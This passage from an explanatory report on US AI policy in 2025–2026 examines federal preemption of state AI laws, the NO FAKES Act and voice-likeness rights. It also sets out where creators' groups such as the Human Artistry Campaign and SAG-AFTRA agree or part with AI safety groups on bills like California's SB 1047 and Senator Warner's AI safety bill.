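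The package then stalled. At the end of June the House passed its own children's safety package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Over the summer Cruz told Trump that the larger deal had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story. When Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act alone in September, Cruz blocked it. Passing it alone would have given creators their likeness right without preempting other AI laws, and supporters of preemption would have had less to offer them.

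Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states meanwhile kept passing AI laws, but narrower ones than before, on subjects such as children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and preventing AI-caused catastrophes. Federal pressure may still have had some effect. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one, based on notices to consumers, while it faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

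Congress had not passed a general preemption law by the end of November 2026, and Democrats will control the House from January. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, as the leading proposal. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Likeness laws fall outside these areas, so creators would have little direct reason to fight the bill even if it overrode stronger state safety laws.

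### Could a likeness right buy creators' consent?

In its 2025 letter, the campaign objected to preemption without a federal baseline, which leaves room for such a bargain. It also supports the NO FAKES Act, which would override some state laws. But the campaign does not seem to have taken a prominent public position on the executive order, the White House framework or the June package, so its view of the wider bargain is unknown.

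Several of the campaign's members and allies have stated their positions more openly. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), released by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in April 2026, lists the RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association, the Authors Guild and the Motion Picture Association as supporters of her draft. The list does not name the campaign, but it ends with "and more", so the omission is only weak evidence that the campaign disagreed.

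These endorsements show that creative-industry groups will support a federal rulebook, but not that a likeness right alone would win their support. David Israelite of the music publishers praised the draft's protection from "fake fair use arguments", and the Copyright Alliance singled out its provisions on training. Supporting the draft also didn't necessarily mean sacrificing other people's protections, since Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had fought the moratorium, backed it too.

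The White House framework is a better test because it offered a likeness right and left the question of training to the courts. SAG-AFTRA, which had signed the 2025 letter, welcomed the framework, saying that members' voices and likenesses "are not raw material to be used without consent" (quoted in Kornick, 2026). In *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, the Recording Academy, another signatory, described leaving training to the courts as a concession to creators. Neither organisation responded to the framework as it had to the moratorium, though this does not show that they accepted its limits on the states.

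A likeness right would probably satisfy some members of the coalition much more than others. Suppose Congress passed the NO FAKES Act together with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. An actor would gain a federal claim against anyone who published a clone of them. A songwriter who suspected a company had trained on their songs would gain nothing, and could lose the state disclosure law they would need to prove it. Groups representing actors and singers would therefore have more reason to accept the deal than those representing songwriters, authors or session musicians.

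People outside the creative industries would have no part in the bargain. The 2025 letter defended state proposals on discrimination and bias, but a right over one's voice would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. If creators' groups accepted such a deal, opponents of preemption would lose a sympathetic ally with unusual access to Tennessee's Republicans, but they would still have the governors, child-safety groups and conservative activists who helped defeat the moratorium in 2025.

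### Has likeness law served as a model?

Voice-cloning laws could also have influenced AI regulation by giving legislators wording or mechanisms to copy. The clearest example is one likeness law borrowing from another. Roll Call reports that the NO FAKES Act drew on the ELVIS Act and has a similar provision for record labels.

No broader AI statute appears to have borrowed from either. Blackburn's draft placed the NO FAKES Act beside rules on chatbots, product liability and the testing of advanced models, but it did not extend the likeness mechanism to those subjects. That would be difficult because a likeness law gives an identifiable person a claim after someone has imitated them, while laws on catastrophic risk are meant to make developers test their models and disclose dangers before anyone is hurt.

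## Where do creators and AI safety groups agree, and where do they part?

AI safety groups want governments to act before advanced AI leads to a disaster. They worry that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that people will lose control of AI systems. The Human Artistry Campaign is more concerned with what is already happening to singers, actors and authors.

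Creators and AI safety groups have still worked together, mainly to oppose deepfakes and support one California bill. Creators took part as individual artists or through organisations such as SAG-AFTRA. The campaign does not appear to have joined any of these efforts in its own name.

### Two sets of aims

| | Human Artistry Campaign | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm feared | Unauthorised imitation, unpaid training and lost income | Catastrophic misuse and loss of human control |
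| Likely victims | Performers, authors and copyright owners | Potentially everyone |
| Main remedies | Likeness rights, training licences and disclosure of training material | Testing, disclosure of risks and binding safety standards; for some groups, limits on development |
| Faster AI progress | Welcome if developers get consent and pay | Dangerous if safety work can't keep up |

A developer could satisfy creators and do nothing for AI safety groups, or the reverse. One company might buy a licence for every song, novel and scientific paper it trains on, but its model could still help someone design a pathogen, perhaps using what it learned from the licensed papers. Another might test its model thoroughly and keep it under firm human control, but train it on pirated novels without paying the novelists.

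Creators and AI safety groups differ most on the pace of AI progress. In *@Human_Artistry Campaign Endorses NO FAKES Act to Protect Personhood from AI* (2025), the campaign called the bill a step forward "for American leadership", and it has also argued that licensing would help the United States compete. A record company that owns a share of an AI music service benefits directly from the service's growth.

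Safety groups disagree about how much to restrict AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, wants to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity) until there is wide agreement that it is safe. Encode AI, which began as a student movement, has asked for much less. It promoted California's SB 53, a 2025 bill on the most advanced models, partly to keep the state at the forefront of innovation.

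A safety group might support training licences simply because they would make AI development more expensive. But licences would probably be a poor way to slow it down. The companies building the most capable models can most easily afford them, and the price of a licence depends on the value of the songs or books, not on how dangerous the model is.

### Transparency and liability

Creators and AI safety groups both ask for transparency, but about different things. SAG-AFTRA sponsored California's AB 412, introduced in 2025, to reveal which copyrighted works developers use in training. According to Encode AI, SB 53 would make a small number of large developers publish information about their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report major safety incidents. Neither group would learn much from the disclosures the other wants. A songwriter preparing a lawsuit, for example, would have little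 use for a report on whether a model can help hackers.

Legislators could require disclosure about both training data and catastrophic risks, and some creators have asked for both. In September 2024 the president of the National Association of Voice Actors and a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy jointly urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign AB 2013, which dealt with training data, and SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

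On liability, creators and AI safety groups agree most clearly about deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024 with a coalition that included SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *Campaign against Deepfakes*, ControlAI says it "spearheaded" the coalition, whose members came mostly from outside the field of AI risk.

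An open letter that month, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", asked governments to make AI companies prevent their products from producing harmful deepfakes, and to set criminal penalties for people who knowingly create or spread them. More than 400 people from entertainment, universities and politics signed it within days, according to Carrier Management (2024). The singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance, a musicians' non-profit, joined the Ban Deepfakes coalition that August. Lennox said that "we need to hold the tech companies whose AI models enable this harm accountable", quoted in Cumming (2024).

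These demands go further than the NO FAKES Act, which protects the makers of general-purpose models from liability when a user clones someone's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA has supported both approaches. OpenAI and YouTube have endorsed the narrower bill, and they would have much more to lose from liability throughout the supply chain.

The deepfake coalition also defined the harm more narrowly than the music industry does. The Future of Life Institute defined deepfakes as non-consensual AI-generated voices, images or videos made to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud or spread misinformation. A song that openly uses a clone of a famous singer's voice might not fit this definition, but the labels want to stop such songs.

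### Hollywood and SB 1047

SB 1047 is the best example of creators supporting a law aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safeguards against disasters such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, and be able to shut down their models. Developers that caused a disaster without proper safeguards could have faced civil liability. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, supported the bill, and its director co-sponsored it.

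SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September 2024, after the legislature had passed SB 1047. The union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also cited its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step". The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) points out that the bill was not designed to address deepfakes or stolen likenesses, and suggests that the union and the women's groups that sent similar letters saw strategic value in joining the coalition.

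More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures then signed a separate letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The signers included Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay, the songwriter Diane Warren, and SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator. They thanked Newsom for signing laws to protect artists, but said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". SAG-AFTRA says it co-founded the Human Artistry Campaign, but it wrote to Newsom in its own name. The campaign does not seem to have taken a position on the bill.

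Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence. He also argued that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

The letters brought the bill publicity but did not change the outcome. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed the digital replica laws that actors wanted, so the union already had what it needed most from him. It still supported SB 1047, which suggests its interest in safety went beyond trading favours.

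### The superintelligence statement

Some artists have gone further than SAG-AFTRA by signing the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute listed the musicians Kate Bush and Grimes and the actors Natasha Lyonne and Stephen Fry among them, and Fortune (2025) also named will.i.am. Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both this statement and the earlier SB 1047 letter.

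These artists signed as individuals, so their signatures show that some well-known creators share the safety groups' fears, but not that the labels, publishers and unions in the Human Artistry Campaign do. The statement contains no demands about consent or payment, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect today's music generators.

### Blocking a bill and passing one

Creators and safety groups both opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but its defeat may not mean they could pass laws together. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI and its risks, argued after the vote that passing a bill needs a very different coalition. Opponents of a bad bill can use any available objection, including ones that are not their main concern, and they need only a few members of the majority to break ranks. Supporters of a good bill have to explain why its central purpose matters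 and give people with other concerns a reason to support it.

The moratorium's opponents could ask for the same vote without agreeing on what AI law should contain. According to statements collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, the Writers Guild of America East wanted senators to remove the provision, as did a dockworkers' union worried about automation in ports and a road-safety group worried about self-driving cars. To write a law together, they would have had to agree on which problems it covered, who enforced it and what happened to state rules.

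Mowshowitz also observed that hardly anyone in the debate had mentioned catastrophic risk. The public arguments were about children, privacy, creators and hostility to large technology companies. One reader of his account drew the opposite lesson, that a good bill might pass more easily if its supporters added provisions that other groups cared about. Both strategies can work, but each added provision may bring new opponents.

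The Senate offered a partial test on 29 September 2026. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, the title given by Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to:

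- adopt safety plans
- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Democrats Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, and Andy Kim spoke for Warner's bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said that federal standards also had to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". In a newspaper article the same day, Republican Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing, but not in support of the bill.

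There is no evidence that the Human Artistry Campaign or any other creative group endorsed the bill. It did not yet have a number, so outside groups may have had little time to respond. But creators were also missing from a broader appeal two weeks earlier, when 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and independent audits. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, consumer groups and the Institute for Family Studies, but no performers' union, record-industry body or authors' group.

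Creative groups probably could not have saved Warner's bill that day, because one objection was enough to stop it. Cruz used the same procedure a day later to block the NO FAKES Act, despite bipartisan support. Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story. Senators had also blocked a Republican's bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, earlier in September, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.

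The episode is therefore consistent with Mowshowitz's argument but doesn't prove it. The groups that had opposed the moratorium together were now asking for different bills. A committee vote or a full Senate debate would be a better test, because extra supporters could change the result without persuading every senator.

### Should they work more closely?

Creators could bring safety groups a much larger audience. Freiberger reports in *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes* that the union represents about 160,000 people and that its open letter for the NO FAKES Act drew more than 16,000 signatures. Safety groups tried to use this kind of reach during the SB 1047 campaign, when the bill's sponsors offered online creators talking points and draft scripts for short videos.

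Creators also have allies in both parties. Many of the Hollywood figures who wrote to Newsom were prominent Democrats, while the music industry has close ties to Tennessee's Republicans. Only Democrats spoke about Warner's bill on the Senate floor, so access to Republicans would be especially useful. That access would be less useful if those Republicans cared about voice cloning but not about testing advanced models.

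Sharing opponents gives creators and AI safety groups less reason to ally than it may seem, because a company can help one camp while fighting the other. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, but OpenAI and Google's YouTube support the NO FAKES Act. Anthropic told Newsom that the revised SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge, and a year later it settled with authors over pirated books.

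Copyright could divide the safety groups' supporters too. Public Knowledge signed the September 2026 letter asking for binding safety standards, but it opposes the NO FAKES Act as drafted because it fears the bill would suppress satire. One of its staff also co-wrote the February criticism of the campaign's position on training licences. Adding licences to a safety bill might attract songwriters and authors but lose Public Knowledge's support.

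Mowshowitz's complaint about the moratorium debate points to another drawback. If safety groups rely on arguments about copyright and children, legislators may address those concerns and do nothing about catastrophic risk. For creators, a voice-cloning bill that already has wide support could become harder to pass if it also had to settle how the government tests advanced models.

Each camp also has reason to fear that the other will make a separate deal. Creators could accept a federal likeness right in return for limits on state laws. Safety groups could face a similar choice. Senate negotiators have considered a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress wrote it broadly, such a bill might remove the state disclosure rules that songwriters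 and authors rely on.

The safety groups' September letter asked Congress to let states go beyond federal standards, so that bargain would be awkward for them to accept. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a safety bill had reached a standstill. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the November election.
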